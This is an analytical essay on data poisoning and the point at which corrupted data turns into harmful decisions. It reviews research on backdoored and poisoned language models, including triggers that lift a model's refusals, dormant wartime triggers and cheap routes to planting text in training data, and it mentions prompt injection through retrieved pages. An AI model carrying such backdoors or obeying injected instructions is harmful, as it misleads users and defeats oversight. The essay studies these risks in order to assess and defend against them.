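# When data poisoning leads to harmful decisions

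## What separates a harmful decision from a less accurate model

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition, alteration or removal of data so that a system that learns from the data, or relies on it, goes wrong. These systems are mostly machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A common example is a spam filter, which sorts new mail using what it learned from mail already marked as spam or legitimate. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company could use a customer's spam filter against a competitor without breaking into it. The company floods the customer's inbox with junk mail that contains the competitor's name, the filter learns to associate the name with spam, and the competitor's genuine offers stop arriving. NIST (2025), the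 US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

Corrupted data is a wider term than poisoned data because it covers anything false or misleading, whether through attack, error or age. Much of it does no significant harm. A model can lose several points of accuracy without leaving the people who depend on it much worse off, but it can also keep nearly all its accuracy and still make a mistake that sends an ambulance to the wrong town. A material decision failure is a decision that corrupted data changed for the worse, causing real loss of life, health, money, liberty or rights.

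### From a record to an action

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients should receive a drug against a dangerous infection. A nurse records one patient's temperature and blood values and, a week later, whether the infection developed. That record joins thousands of others as training data, the examples the model learns from. Engineers clean the data, remove duplicates and put the values on a common scale. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples as closely as possible. Finally, the engineers test the model on examples they held back from training.

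Months later a new patient arrives. The finished system takes in this patient's readings and perhaps older notes that it retrieves from the hospital's files. Both are collected data, meaning the records, sensor readings or documents that a finished system uses when it makes a decision. The model returns an estimate, say a 47% risk of infection, and a decision rule turns the estimate into an action. If the rule is "treat if the risk is above 50%", this patient does not get the drug.

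Corruption can enter at almost every point along this path. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers collection the most exposed stage because developers often take data from public sets and websites they do not control. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write that an attacker can send false samples directly to a system that gathers them, such as a chatbot or a database of user profiles, or put them on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. They consider changing records the developer already holds a less realistic threat, since the attacker would first have to break in.

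Cleaning the data is a limited defence. Hershkovitz points out that removing duplicates and normalising values can also remove the irregularities that would have revealed tampering. Cinà and colleagues explain that when developers hire an outside firm to train their model, a dishonest trainer can return one that passes the buyer's accuracy test and still misbehaves in ways the trainer chose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in more stages, first on vast amounts of web text, then on smaller sets of example answers, and then on human ratings of their replies. The smaller sets are easier to influence, though Hershkovitz concedes that attacks at these stages remain largely theoretical for language models in use.

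In training, thousands of true records often outweigh a false one. If the false record does change the model's parameters, though, it can affect the estimate for every later patient with a similar case. At lookup, no other records offset the error. If a clerk has filed another person's blood values under a new patient's name, the estimate for that patient is immediately wrong, even though the model is sound.

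Specialists disagree on whether poisoning includes false data that a finished system looks up. NIST uses the word only for attacks during training. Hershkovitz starts from a similar definition but extends the discussion to the knowledge sources from which finished systems retrieve their answers. The distinction makes no practical difference to the patient, but it is important to whoever has to repair the system. Correcting a file fixes a lookup error, while methods for removing a bad influence from a trained model are still immature and expensive.

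### What the kinds of poisoning change

The least targeted kind of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. NIST calls it availability poisoning because users cannot rely on a model that is wrong too often; other researchers call it "indiscriminate". The simplest method is to flip labels. In an illustration by Cinà and colleagues, an attacker labels pictures of dogs as parrots and pictures of parrots as dogs, which tilts the boundary the model draws between the two. The attacker has to flip a great many labels, which may arouse suspicion. Lu and colleagues found that existing attacks of this simple sort often fail against deep neural networks, the many-layered models that dominate current AI, and had to design a stronger one. According to NIST, ordinary performance measures usually reveal the damage.

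Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for chosen cases. For example, the model labels one particular photograph of a dog as a parrot but labels nearly every other picture correctly. Feature collision does this without any wrong labels in the training data. The attacker adds faint noise to pictures of parrots until the model's internal representation of them matches its representation of the chosen dog. Anyone who inspects the training data still sees parrots labelled as parrots. Cinà and colleagues note that the technique works only when a developer adapts a ready-made model without retraining the part that extracts features, because retraining that part removes the collision.

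An attacker may also want to harm a whole group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) introduced attacks on a subgroup of the data, such as cases with shared characteristics. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these between indiscriminate and targeted attacks, because the attacker needs to know the type of case in advance but not the individual cases. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, but larger groups require more poisoned examples. At a welfare agency, such an attack could cause applicants from one district to be wrongly refused while the national error rate hardly changes. Jagielski and Severi proved that, under some assumptions, no defence against these attacks is possible.

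Backdoor poisoning changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears in the input. In 2017 Gu and colleagues showed that a yellow sticker on a stop sign could make a poisoned classifier read it as a speed-limit sign, while the classifier still read unmarked signs correctly. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the input, where the trigger has to appear. Hershkovitz worries about backdoors that lie dormant until a crisis, since a defender could not know beforehand whether the model was clean.

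None of these labels is a measure of how much harm an attack does. The attack on the spam filter is targeted, but the customer only misses some promotions, while an indiscriminate attack on a model that sets drug doses could kill patients before anyone checks the model's accuracy.

Harm can also occur without an attack. The US NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Drift occurs when the world changes and the data or the model does not keep up. In the guidance's table of the AI lifecycle, tampering can begin at data collection, while drift appears only once the system is in use. The agencies add that third-party data may be inaccurate "either unintentionally or through malicious intent".

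A wrong estimate of 47% leaves the patient untreated whether a saboteur or a clerk produced it, but the cause affects what a case can prove. An accident can show that a decision process let false data lead to an action, but not that an attacker would have been able to put the data there. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, despite its scale, is therefore only indirect evidence about poisoning, because its reported cause is outdated records rather than an attacker. Laboratory attacks show that someone can change a model's output, but they usually leave open whether anyone would have acted on it.

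### Margin, stake and decision loss

Two quantities connect a false estimate to a harmful decision. The margin is how far an estimate can move before the decision changes. Write *e* for the estimate that clean data would have given and *t* for the threshold in the decision rule. The margin is then the distance between them:

*m* = |*e* − *t*|

With the threshold at 50%, a patient whose true estimate is 53% has a margin of 3 points, and one at 90% has a margin of 40. If corruption lowers every estimate by 5 points, the first patient drops to 48% and loses the treatment, while the second drops to 85% and still gets it. A third patient, at 30%, was already below the threshold, so dropping to 25% only moves the estimate further from it and the patient goes untreated either way. This corruption is a systematic bias, an error that pushes estimates in one direction and does not average out as data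 grows. It changed all three estimates but only one decision. A decision is robust to bias when it stays the same even though the estimates behind it are biased.

The stake is what is lost in one case when the wrong option is chosen. For a patient who would have died without the drug, the stake is a life. For someone who would have recovered regardless, it may be a few more days in bed. Adding up the stakes of all changed decisions gives the decision loss:

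*L* = the sum of the stakes *s* over every decision that the corruption changed

The formula assumes that each change made things worse. But corruption sometimes corrects a mistake by accident, and a full account would subtract that gain.

Corruption therefore does material harm only if it moves the estimate towards the threshold by more than the margin, which changes the decision, and the stake is large enough for that change to matter. Accuracy doesn't measure either condition, because it gives every wrong answer the same weight, however close it was to the threshold and whatever harm it caused.

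Suppose an organisation uses a model to help make 10,000 decisions. Corruption A changes 300 of them from right to wrong, all near-ties in which the wrong option costs $10. Corruption B changes only five from right to wrong, but each mistake costs $1 million.

| | Corruption A | Corruption B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions flipped | 300 | 5 |
| Stake per decision | $10 | $1 million |
| Fall in accuracy | 3 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
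| Decision loss | $3,000 | $5 million |

B changes one-sixtieth as many decisions as A but causes more than 1,600 times the financial loss. At a loss of $10 per decision, A would have to change 500,000 decisions to do equal damage, which is fifty times as many as the organisation makes.

The smaller loss is also the one a reviewer would notice. If the model is normally right 90% of the time and the reviewer checks a random 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by about one percentage point. A drop of 3 points would therefore stand out, but a drop of 0.05 points would not. The sample also has a 59% chance of containing none of the five costly errors. Checking all 10,000 decisions would include them, but a reviewer who looks only at the overall score would still attribute five extra errors among roughly a thousand to chance.

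A targeted attack is the obvious way to produce B, because an attacker can find the five expensive cases and push each past its margin. Accidental errors can also reach such cases. Suppose the organisation's only million-dollar decisions are those five, and a faulty database flips 300 decisions at random, regardless of margin. The chance that at least one of the five is flipped is about one in seven, and the expected loss is some $150,000, nearly all of it from those five. Random errors are therefore also dangerous when a few cases carry most of the value.

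### Failures that cost mainly trust

Some of the best-known cases of poisoned AI involve hardly any decision loss in this sense. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations with people on Twitter. BBC's *Tay* reports that it soon began denying the Holocaust. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users, switched the bot off within 24 hours and apologised. Hershkovitz presents Tay as a case of data poisoning, as do Cinà and colleagues, but the evidence may not support this, because Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many people believed users had simply told the bot to "repeat after me", and that it had then also added the phrases to its vocabulary. If Tay mostly repeated them, very little went wrong with its learning. Either way, the tweets were hurtful and embarrassed Microsoft, but nobody was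 relying on Tay to choose a treatment or approve a loan.

Ten years later, a false report of a president's death had a similar outcome. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai write absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will take them in. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reproduces one post, which said that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. The group had existed only since January, and Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* put its membership at 45,000. A website called WKNA49 ran the story as news. Search Assist, which writes short answers above the results on the search engine DuckDuckGo, then showed users an answer saying that Trump was dead. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited the WKNA49 article next to an unrelated ABC News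 report. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that the feature had been "deliberately tricked".

The false story most likely entered when Search Assist searched the web. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the tool scans the web for relevant material and generates an answer from what it finds, so the pranksters did not need to influence any training data. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to the pranksters' campaign and partly to an AI that combined its sources badly.

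*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test in which a single invented web page about hot-dog-eating technology journalists changed the answers of Google's AI and ChatGPT, but not those of Claude. Products also differed widely in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which compared AI search summaries. Google's debunked false narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

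Dellinger describes the harm from the rabies story as damage to DuckDuckGo's reputation, and that seems right. A user who read that the president was dead could open any newspaper's website and find out otherwise. If the same sentence had gone to a trading program with a rule to sell shares when a president dies, the same corruption could have lost millions before anyone read the story.

Hershkovitz regards the loss of trust in shared sources as a national-security harm in its own right. The point is fair, but the loss is hard to measure until it changes what people do. Lost trust leads to a harmful decision if, for example, users stop believing a search engine that is usually right and one of them then ignores a correct warning about a contaminated medicine.

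Researchers disagree about what most often determines whether corrupted data causes material harm. One view is that a few well-placed records are enough, because an attacker can target the cases that matter and change those decisions while overall accuracy holds. A second view is that many decisions survive biased data, because the bias is often smaller than the margin between the best option and the next best. A third view is that the harm depends on the decision process. The same false record may lead to embarrassment or death, depending on who or what acts on it and whether anyone checks it first.

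## The view that a few well-placed records are enough

Researchers who study attacks on AI often care more about where false records are placed than how many there are, because a developer's usual tests reveal little about the few outputs that lead to expensive or dangerous decisions. Hershkovitz argues this from a national-security standpoint, and several laboratory experiments support parts of the argument.

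### The security case

Hershkovitz starts from the claim that poisoning takes less effort than hacking or propaganda. A conventional hacker has to break into a protected system, and a propagandist has to get people to read something, but a poisoner can leave false material in a public place and wait for developers to collect it. Hershkovitz writes that an effective attack keeps accuracy on clean data within about 1% of its original level, so a poisoned model can pass certification. Other organisations then download the approved model, build it into their own products and inherit the fault, although nobody attacked them.

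Many of the examples in the memorandum involve systems that fail in only a small share of cases. One is a fraud detector that has learned to let certain illicit payments through. It could be right about 99.9% of transfers and still be very valuable to the one gang whose transfers it ignores. Another is a disease-surveillance system that works normally until it misses an important outbreak.

Placing false records can be cheap. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich described two ways to do it. The first relies on the copies of itself that Wikipedia publishes on a predictable schedule, which AI developers use for training. Someone who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Hershkovitz reports the researchers' conservative estimate that this method could reach at least 6.5% of English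 Wikipedia's articles. The second method relies on large image collections that store web addresses instead of pictures. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old address. About $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of such a collection.

The researchers showed only that these routes were open, but the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news sites, has actually tried something similar. Investigators found over 1,900 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, nearly half of them in the Russian edition. Hershkovitz calls this successful poisoning of AI training data and points out that chatbots gave no warning when asked about the network's stories. The evidence for that claim is thin, because a chatbot may have found the stories through a web search, and a missing warning does not show that training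 changed the answer. The links do show that a determined group can get its material into a source that developers use.

Ordinary testing helps least against backdoors, because the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears. Hershkovitz suggests triggers that would never occur in peacetime, such as a visual pattern on an adversary's vehicles or a kind of radio interference that arises only in war. An army could test an image-recognition model for years without showing it the pattern, and other units and agencies might adopt the model in the meantime. Once fighting began, the pattern would appear and the model would fail just when commanders relied on it most. The failure would also look like drift, since conditions would have changed, and the attacker could deny involvement.

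Such a trigger selects high-stakes cases efficiently because the attacker does not have to know years ahead which decisions will matter, only what they will have in common. Hershkovitz concludes that governments cannot deter an attack they have not detected and should prepare to work with partly compromised systems. The idea also has supporters on the offensive side, and the memorandum cites a paper by Conti on data poisoning as a covert weapon for the United States.

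However, none of the memorandum's four case studies involves a backdoor that lay dormant in a working system. The claim is also hard to test in the field, because a model with a dormant backdoor would look like one that had never been poisoned. The evidence has to come from experiments on whether attackers can plant such backdoors and whether the backdoors last.

### Errors that stay inside one group

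An attacker can do without a trigger by choosing a type of case instead, as in the subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and Severi. Simple arithmetic explains why the overall score may hardly move. Let *p* be the group's share of all cases, *T* the rise in the error rate inside the group and *C* the rise outside it. Then:

fall in accuracy = *p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

If the group makes up 1% of cases and the model's decisions outside it stay the same, accuracy cannot fall by more than one percentage point, even if the model gets every member of the group wrong. A reviewer who checks a thousand randomly chosen decisions would struggle to tell that drop from chance variation.

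In the experiments, the attacker never saw the victim's training data, only a separate sample of the same kind. The attacker trained a model on this sample and used its internal representation to sort the cases into 100 clusters. The attacker then picked a cluster, gave cases from it the same wrong label, and added them to the victim's training set. Jagielski and Severi expect groups close to the model's decision boundary to be easier targets. Cases in these groups have a small margin, meaning the model is nearly undecided about them, so a small change in the model is enough to flip its prediction.

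One test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Adding roughly 180 false records to 25,000 genuine training images raised the error rate by an average of 62 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups out of 100. That average doesn't measure the effect on a typical group, but an attacker can also pick the most vulnerable groups.

Another test used a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by education, race and sex. Poisoning cut the model's accuracy for Black women whose highest qualification was a high school diploma from 91.4% to 76.7%. A lender who relied on the poisoned model would have misjudged the incomes of about 23% of these women, instead of about 9%.

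The false records also did some damage outside the groups. In the photograph test, the error rate there rose by 1.3 points on average. For a group of 1%, the formula gives a fall in accuracy of 0.6 points from inside the group and 1.3 from outside, or 1.9 in total. The total was about 3.3 points in a test on photographs of faces, nearly all of it from outside the group, and well under one point in a test on film reviews. The one-point ceiling is therefore a best case for the attacker. Still, a developer who has no clean version of the model for comparison may not notice a fall of two or three points.

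Jagielski and Severi's impossibility result applies to learning algorithms that label each group using only that group's records. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 records from 1,000 separate groups, so the smallest group has at most 100 records. An attacker adds an equal number of records that look like that group but carry the opposite label. The group now contains as many poisoned records as genuine ones, and nothing in the data shows which are genuine. The theorem states that some attack of at most this size leaves such an algorithm with less than an even chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data.

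The proof assumes that the groups do not overlap, that there are only two labels and that the algorithm decides group by group. Some simple methods work this way, such as giving a new case the label of its nearest neighbours. The evidence that neural networks do so is only suggestive, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. The theorem also covers only defences that run without human input. A developer could get around the theorem by having people check a varied set of test cases and measuring accuracy for each group separately, but would need some idea of which groups to look at. Automatic defences that discard badly fitting records protected some groups and left others no better off.

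### Warfarin and the dose a model recommends

The medical experiments come closer to a harmful decision, because a photograph in the wrong category harms nobody. Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much causes bleeding, and too little allows clots. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked models that predict a patient's weekly dose from personal details, genes and other medicines. Their data came from real patients, but no doctor used the resulting predictions.

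To build the attack, the researchers started with a set of false patient records, trained the model on the real and false records together, and calculated which small change to each false record would increase the model's error most. They made those changes, retrained the model, and repeated the process until the error stopped rising. With false records making up 20% of the training data, most patients' predicted doses changed drastically. The figures below are for LASSO and ridge regression, two common ways of fitting a straight-line formula to data.

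| Share of patients | Minimum change in dose, LASSO | Minimum change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and for someone on that dose a change of 139% is about 42 mg. The paper's introduction calls some of these numbers averages, and Hershkovitz repeats this, but they are percentiles. Half the patients had a change of at least 139% under LASSO. That is worse than an average of 139%, which a few extreme cases could have produced.

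The experiment does not support Hershkovitz's further claim that it proves "small, targeted changes" to medical data can misdirect treatment. One record in five was false, and the attack aimed to increase the error for everyone. The attack was untargeted even when 8% of records were false, a level at which half the patients still had a change of at least 75%. A developer with a clean set of test patients would have noticed a serious problem. The experiment shows how serious the consequences can be, but it is weak evidence that an attack of this kind would stay hidden.

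A later study, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), used far fewer false records. Because 59 contributors had assembled the warfarin data, each supplying 1.7% of it on average, the researchers asked what one dishonest contributor could do with 2%. Their attacker knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller set of similar data. The attacker picks patients whose correct dose is close to the top or bottom of the plausible range and moves the dose to the opposite end, leaving their other details unchanged. For example, a patient who needs very little warfarin is recorded as needing a great deal.

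Müller and colleagues counted a dose as acceptable if it fell within 20% of the right one. Across seven types of model, the average error rose by a median of 29%, and the number of patients with an acceptable dose fell by a median of 21%. The second figure comes close to counting changed decisions, with the 20% band as the margin, because it changes when an error pushes a patient's dose outside the band but not when the dose stays inside.

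The effect depended heavily on the type of model. Huber regression, which gives less weight to extreme records, was almost unaffected. Its average error rose by less than 1%, and slightly more patients than before got an acceptable dose. For the other models, an error increase of 29% should be visible to anyone who knows how accurate a clean model is. But Müller and colleagues point out that a developer normally takes the test cases from the same collection as the training cases. If the collection contains false records, the test set will too, and the developer will have no clean data to measure the error against.

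Doctors also measure how quickly a warfarin patient's blood clots and adjust the dose accordingly. Some of the bad recommendations would therefore have lasted only until the next test, though an early overdose can do harm before then.

### Harmful answers from medical language models

A language model's output is harder to check because it is prose rather than a dose that can be compared with the correct one. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack by putting false medical information into The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They poisoned text about some medical terms and left text about others unchanged as controls.

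The false text made up 0.001% of the training data. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts (questions designed to draw out bad behaviour) increased by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, which is good evidence that ordinary tests miss this kind of corruption. A benchmark that covers many subjects is unlikely to have more than a few questions on the poisoned topics, so its overall score can stay the same while advice on one treatment gets worse.

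The effect on patients is harder to judge. An increase of 4.8% is modest, and patients who ask ordinary questions might get harmful answers less often than researchers who set out to provoke them. The study measured only the models' answers, and nobody took or refused a medicine because of them.

Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team carried out the work, blames the way developers gather text. Language models "heavily rely on unverified training data", he said in an article by NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. However, when Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, they found that most came from PubMed, which collects published biomedical research. Planting falsehoods there is harder than on an open website. In the same count, depression, stroke and blood pressure appear very often, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest terms. An attacker might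 therefore do best with a false claim about a rarely mentioned drug, because there should be less true text to counter it.

Alber and colleagues tried a defence that does not depend on finding the false documents. It compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It also raised some false alarms, and its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. The check is independent because the database and the model's training text have different origins. It can only test claims on subjects the database covers, so it may miss false claims about new drugs and unusual conditions.

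*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns about hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note that a system reads while it answers. For tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf, it calls this risk "often more pressing than data poisoning". A single document can be enough if the system opens it at the right moment, which supports the broader view that placement matters more than quantity.

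### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers long expected the large volume of text used to train language models to offer some protection against poisoning. They usually described the attacker's task as controlling a percentage of that text, and one earlier study assumed 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

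Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

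The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The false documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

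Adding clean text probably failed to help because it did not contradict the false text. In the warfarin data, a false record is contradicted by the records of real patients who have similar characteristics and ordinary doses. The trigger phrase does not appear in the clean text, so even billions of clean tokens teach the model nothing about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would help offset the extra clean data.

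Consistent with this explanation, Müller and colleagues found that a neural network withstood an older attack that places false records at extreme values, far from most real ones. Even when false records made up 10% of the data, the network's error barely changed, because it could fit the false records and the real ones at the same time. The same ability that protects a network from this kind of broad damage lets an attacker plant a backdoor, which the network learns as an exception without changing its other predictions.

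If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, adding more data doesn't make the attack harder. A larger collection also gives the attacker more places to hide the same 250 documents. However, the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger.

Gibberish is a poor stand-in for a harmful decision because a user who receives a page of random characters knows that something has broken. The team chose it because they could measure it during training. In a second test, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of false examples.

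Souly and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, came closer to real misuse. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard tests stayed close to those of an unpoisoned model. The researchers measured whether the model complied with harmful requests. For harm to result, someone who knew the trigger would still have to ask for something dangerous and use the answer. The attacker would also need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps through an outside contractor, and the researchers note that the feasibility of that route has been studied less.

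### Whether later training removes the fault

Later training might remove a backdoor that a language model acquired in the first stage. Souly and colleagues tested this in part by training the language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, and how quickly it did so depended on how the researchers had mixed in the false examples. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was stronger after 3,000 steps. The team had only three mixtures to compare, so it drew no general conclusion.

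Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives realistic fine-tuning and safety training. Hershkovitz nevertheless cites their paper to support the claim that a few hundred samples can implant backdoors that persist across fine-tuning. That claim goes beyond the evidence, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

Earlier studies suggest that backdoors can persist, but they do not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, but the larger models in the study were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but did not insert them during the first stage of training. Later training can also help an attacker. Hershkovitz cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2025)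 on harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the model.

A backdoor planted to wait for a war might not last until then, which is the scenario's main weakness. A military model might go through many updates between the poisoning and the crisis, and each could weaken the backdoor. But an organisation that rarely retrains its models loses whatever protection those updates would have provided.

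### Attacks outside the laboratory

Critics of this research have long argued that attacks work best under the conditions their inventors choose. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues made this case by retesting published attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions. They found that success depended heavily on details of the set-up. Attacks that had looked powerful often weakened when training included standard steps such as randomly cropping and flipping the images.

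That study is out of date as a measure of what attackers can do, since it predates the work on large language models. But its main criticism still applies to parts of the evidence. An attacker who guesses wrongly about the victim's methods may achieve very little. When Jagielski and Severi chose their groups with a different type of model from the victim's, the damage in the worst-hit groups of photographs fell from about 62 points to 16. The warfarin attack with 2% false records worked on most models but had little effect on Huber regression.

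Because the number of false texts needed is nearly constant, an attacker could plausibly supply enough to affect a large model, but the later obstacles remain. Hershkovitz concedes that an attack with a 95% success rate in the laboratory can still fail if it does not survive model updates or influence the target's decisions. This concession is important because most of the experiments report the success rate.

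No wrong output in these experiments reached a real patient or customer. To estimate the decision loss, researchers would have to trace outputs to the decisions they affect. They could, for example, give doctors recommendations from a clean model and a poisoned one, record which treatments the doctors chose, and weigh each changed choice by its likely consequences. Doctors might change few treatments even if poisoning doubled the number of harmful answers, provided they recognised most of them as absurd. A handful of extra harmful answers could be worse if they looked plausible and concerned a dangerous drug.

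Defenders of the view can reply that an unreliable attack is still worth trying when each attempt takes little effort. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of leaving a working backdoor in a system that somebody relies on. Twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Attempts against a single developer are unlikely to be independent, though, because a filter that catches one batch of false documents will probably catch similar ones. A state that spreads its efforts over many developers, methods and years would come closer to the 64% than a prankster who uses only one method. The view is therefore most convincing when applied to patient, well-funded attackers, the kind who worry Hershkovitz most.

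## The view that many decisions survive biased data

Some statisticians and business researchers argue that a badly wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision, as long as it ranks the best option first. For example, with a treatment threshold of 50%, a patient whose true risk is 90% still gets the drug if the model estimates the risk at 65%. Most of the evidence for this argument concerns ordinary bias, from crude models or unrepresentative data, so deliberate attacks are a harder test of it.

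### Why a wrong probability can give the right answer

In *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, Friedman (1997) wanted to explain why some very simple methods classify so well. One of them, naive Bayes, treats every clue as independent of the others. A naive Bayes spam filter counts "prize" and "winner" as separate pieces of evidence, even though the two words usually appear together. The probabilities naive Bayes produces are often poor, yet its classifications are competitive with those of far more sophisticated methods.

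Write *f* for the true probability that a patient will develop the infection, and suppose that a wrong prediction costs the same in either direction. The best rule is then to predict infection whenever *f* is above 1/2. Even this rule makes mistakes, because the outcome is uncertain. If *f* is 0.80, a prediction of infection is wrong for 20% of such patients, while a prediction of no infection is wrong for 80%. Choosing the wrong side of the threshold therefore adds 60 percentage points to the error rate, which is |2*f* − 1|. In general:

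error rate = |2*f* − 1| × P(wrong side) + the smaller of *f* and 1 − *f*

No model can remove the last term. The training data affects the error rate only through P(wrong side), the probability that the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of 1/2.

To find that probability, imagine training the model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. The estimates will vary around a mean *μ* with a standard deviation *σ*. Friedman assumes that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which is often reasonable because many methods work by averaging over records. Each estimate can then be written as *μ* + *σZ*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When *f* is above 1/2, the decision is wrong if the estimate falls below 1/2:

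P(wrong side) = P(*μ* + *σZ* < 1/2) = P(*Z* < (1/2 − *μ*)/*σ*) = Φ((1/2 − *μ*)/*σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The true probability *f* determines which side of the threshold is correct, but it does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so its distance from the average estimate has no further effect.

Suppose the true value is 0.80, the mean estimate is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The estimates are 20 points too low on average, but the chance of a wrong decision is only Φ(−2), or about 2%, and the error rate rises from the unavoidable 20% to about 21%. If corruption lowers the mean by another 15 points, to 0.45, the chance of a wrong decision becomes Φ(1), or about 84%, and the error rate rises to about 70%.

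Bias can even make a wrong decision less likely. If the true value is 0.55 and the decision depends on whether it exceeds 0.5, estimates that are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, have a 16% chance of falling below 0.5. Estimates that average 0.65 with the same standard deviation are less accurate, but their chance of falling below 0.5 is only about 0.1%.

The formula also suggests that the decisions easiest to change are often the least harmful to get wrong. The penalty |2*f* − 1| is twice the distance between the true probability and the threshold, so it is 6 percentage points for a patient at 53% and 80 points for a patient at 90%. If clean estimates would have been correct, a bias of 5 points can change treatment only for patients within 5 points of the threshold, and it adds at most 10 points to the error rate for any of them.

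That is probably the best argument for expecting modest bias to do modest harm, but it requires a threshold that reflects the harm of each kind of error. In Friedman's general version, the right threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. If missing an infection is ten times as bad as giving an unnecessary drug, the hospital should treat everyone whose chance of infection is above about 9%. If it uses 50% instead, many patients near its threshold will be far better off treated than untreated. For a patient at 53%, withholding the drug has more than ten times the expected harm of giving it, and a 5-point downward bias is enough to make the hospital withhold it. The same problem arises when an organisation applies one threshold to both $10 decisions and million-dollar ones.

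### Why more data does not remove bias

Random error shrinks as data grows because mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. If a thermometer reads too high or too low at random, typically by 1 degree, the average of 100 readings will typically be off by 0.1 degrees. The typical error of an average is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the typical error of one reading and *n* is the number of readings. But if a thermometer always reads half a degree too low, the average of a million readings is still half a degree too low, because no readings are too high to offset the low ones.

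The same distinction applies to a trained model. Quadrupling the data typically halves the standard deviation of its estimates but does not remove a bias in the source. The table applies Friedman's formula to a patient whose true risk is 80%.

| Amount of data | Standard deviation | Chance of a wrong decision, mean estimate 0.60 | Chance of a wrong decision, mean estimate 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
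| Original | 0.10 | 16% | 69% |
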